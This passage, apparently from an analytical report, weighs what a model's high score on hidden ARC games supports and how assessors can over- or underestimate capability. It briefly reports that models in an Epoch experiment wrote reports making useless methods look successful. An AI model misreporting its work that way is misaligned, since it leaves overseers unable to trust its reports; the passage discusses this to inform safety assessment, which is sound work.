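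This is a good answer to critics who count only new representations as reasoning, but it doesn't save the third premise. If reasoning is recombination, its range depends on which patterns the solver has learned and how well it can tell when a combination works. A model could be excellent at reasoning in mathematics and poor at it when designing experiments, which is roughly what Epoch found. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the writer Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The Foundation dislikes the word "jagged" because it makes the unevenness sound arbitrary, while the Foundation thinks the unevenness follows from what the models were trained to do.

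### One score, three claims

Astra's near-perfect result on the hidden ARC games could support any of these claims, depending on how much other evidence there is.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|
| With its reasoning preserved between moves, Astra won nearly all the hidden games, usually in fewer moves than successful human testers | Hidden games, a known harness and a count of moves | ARC Prize's test provides it |
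| Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games that have fixed rules and definite goals | Games whose mechanics Astra had not practised, altered versions of familiar games, and replays that show which theories it held | Strong but incomplete, because OpenAI has not disclosed what Astra practised on |
| Astra can work out unfamiliar rules in any field about as efficiently as a person | ARC scores that predict success at very different tasks, including tasks without quick feedback, among models of similar size and date | Mostly missing, and the results from other tasks are mixed |

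The first claim is secure and the second is probably true. Brockman's remark depends on at least the third, which the puzzle score barely supports. A good result in one new field would make the third claim more plausible but could not establish it.

The choice of claim matters for safety assessments, in which a developer or government body judges what a model could do and how far people can rely on it. An assessor who accepts the third claim too readily might let a model run research or check other models' work with little supervision. In Epoch's experiment, Sol and Fable 5 wrote reports that made useless methods look successful, and the researchers discovered this only by examining the work themselves.

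Underclaiming is just as risky. A model that only recombines what it knows may still be dangerous, because breaking into a computer network may require nothing more than known techniques in an order that suits that network. An assessor who concludes that such a model poses little danger could therefore be wrong, since the harm to the victim doesn't depend on whether the model's method counts as fluid reasoning.

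Low scores can mislead assessors too. In March 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and a safety case that relied on their inability to adapt to unfamiliar environments would have been out of date by September. The harness alone greatly changed Sol's score, so an assessor who tests a model without its memory may badly underestimate it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that if AI speeds up its own development, progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and assess risks.

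Which mistake matters more depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with unsupervised work should assume it can do only what it has already done reliably on that kind of work. If the question is whether the model could cause serious harm, a high ARC score is a reason to test the model directly on the dangerous task, with its memory and tools switched on, and to repeat the test when a new version comes out.
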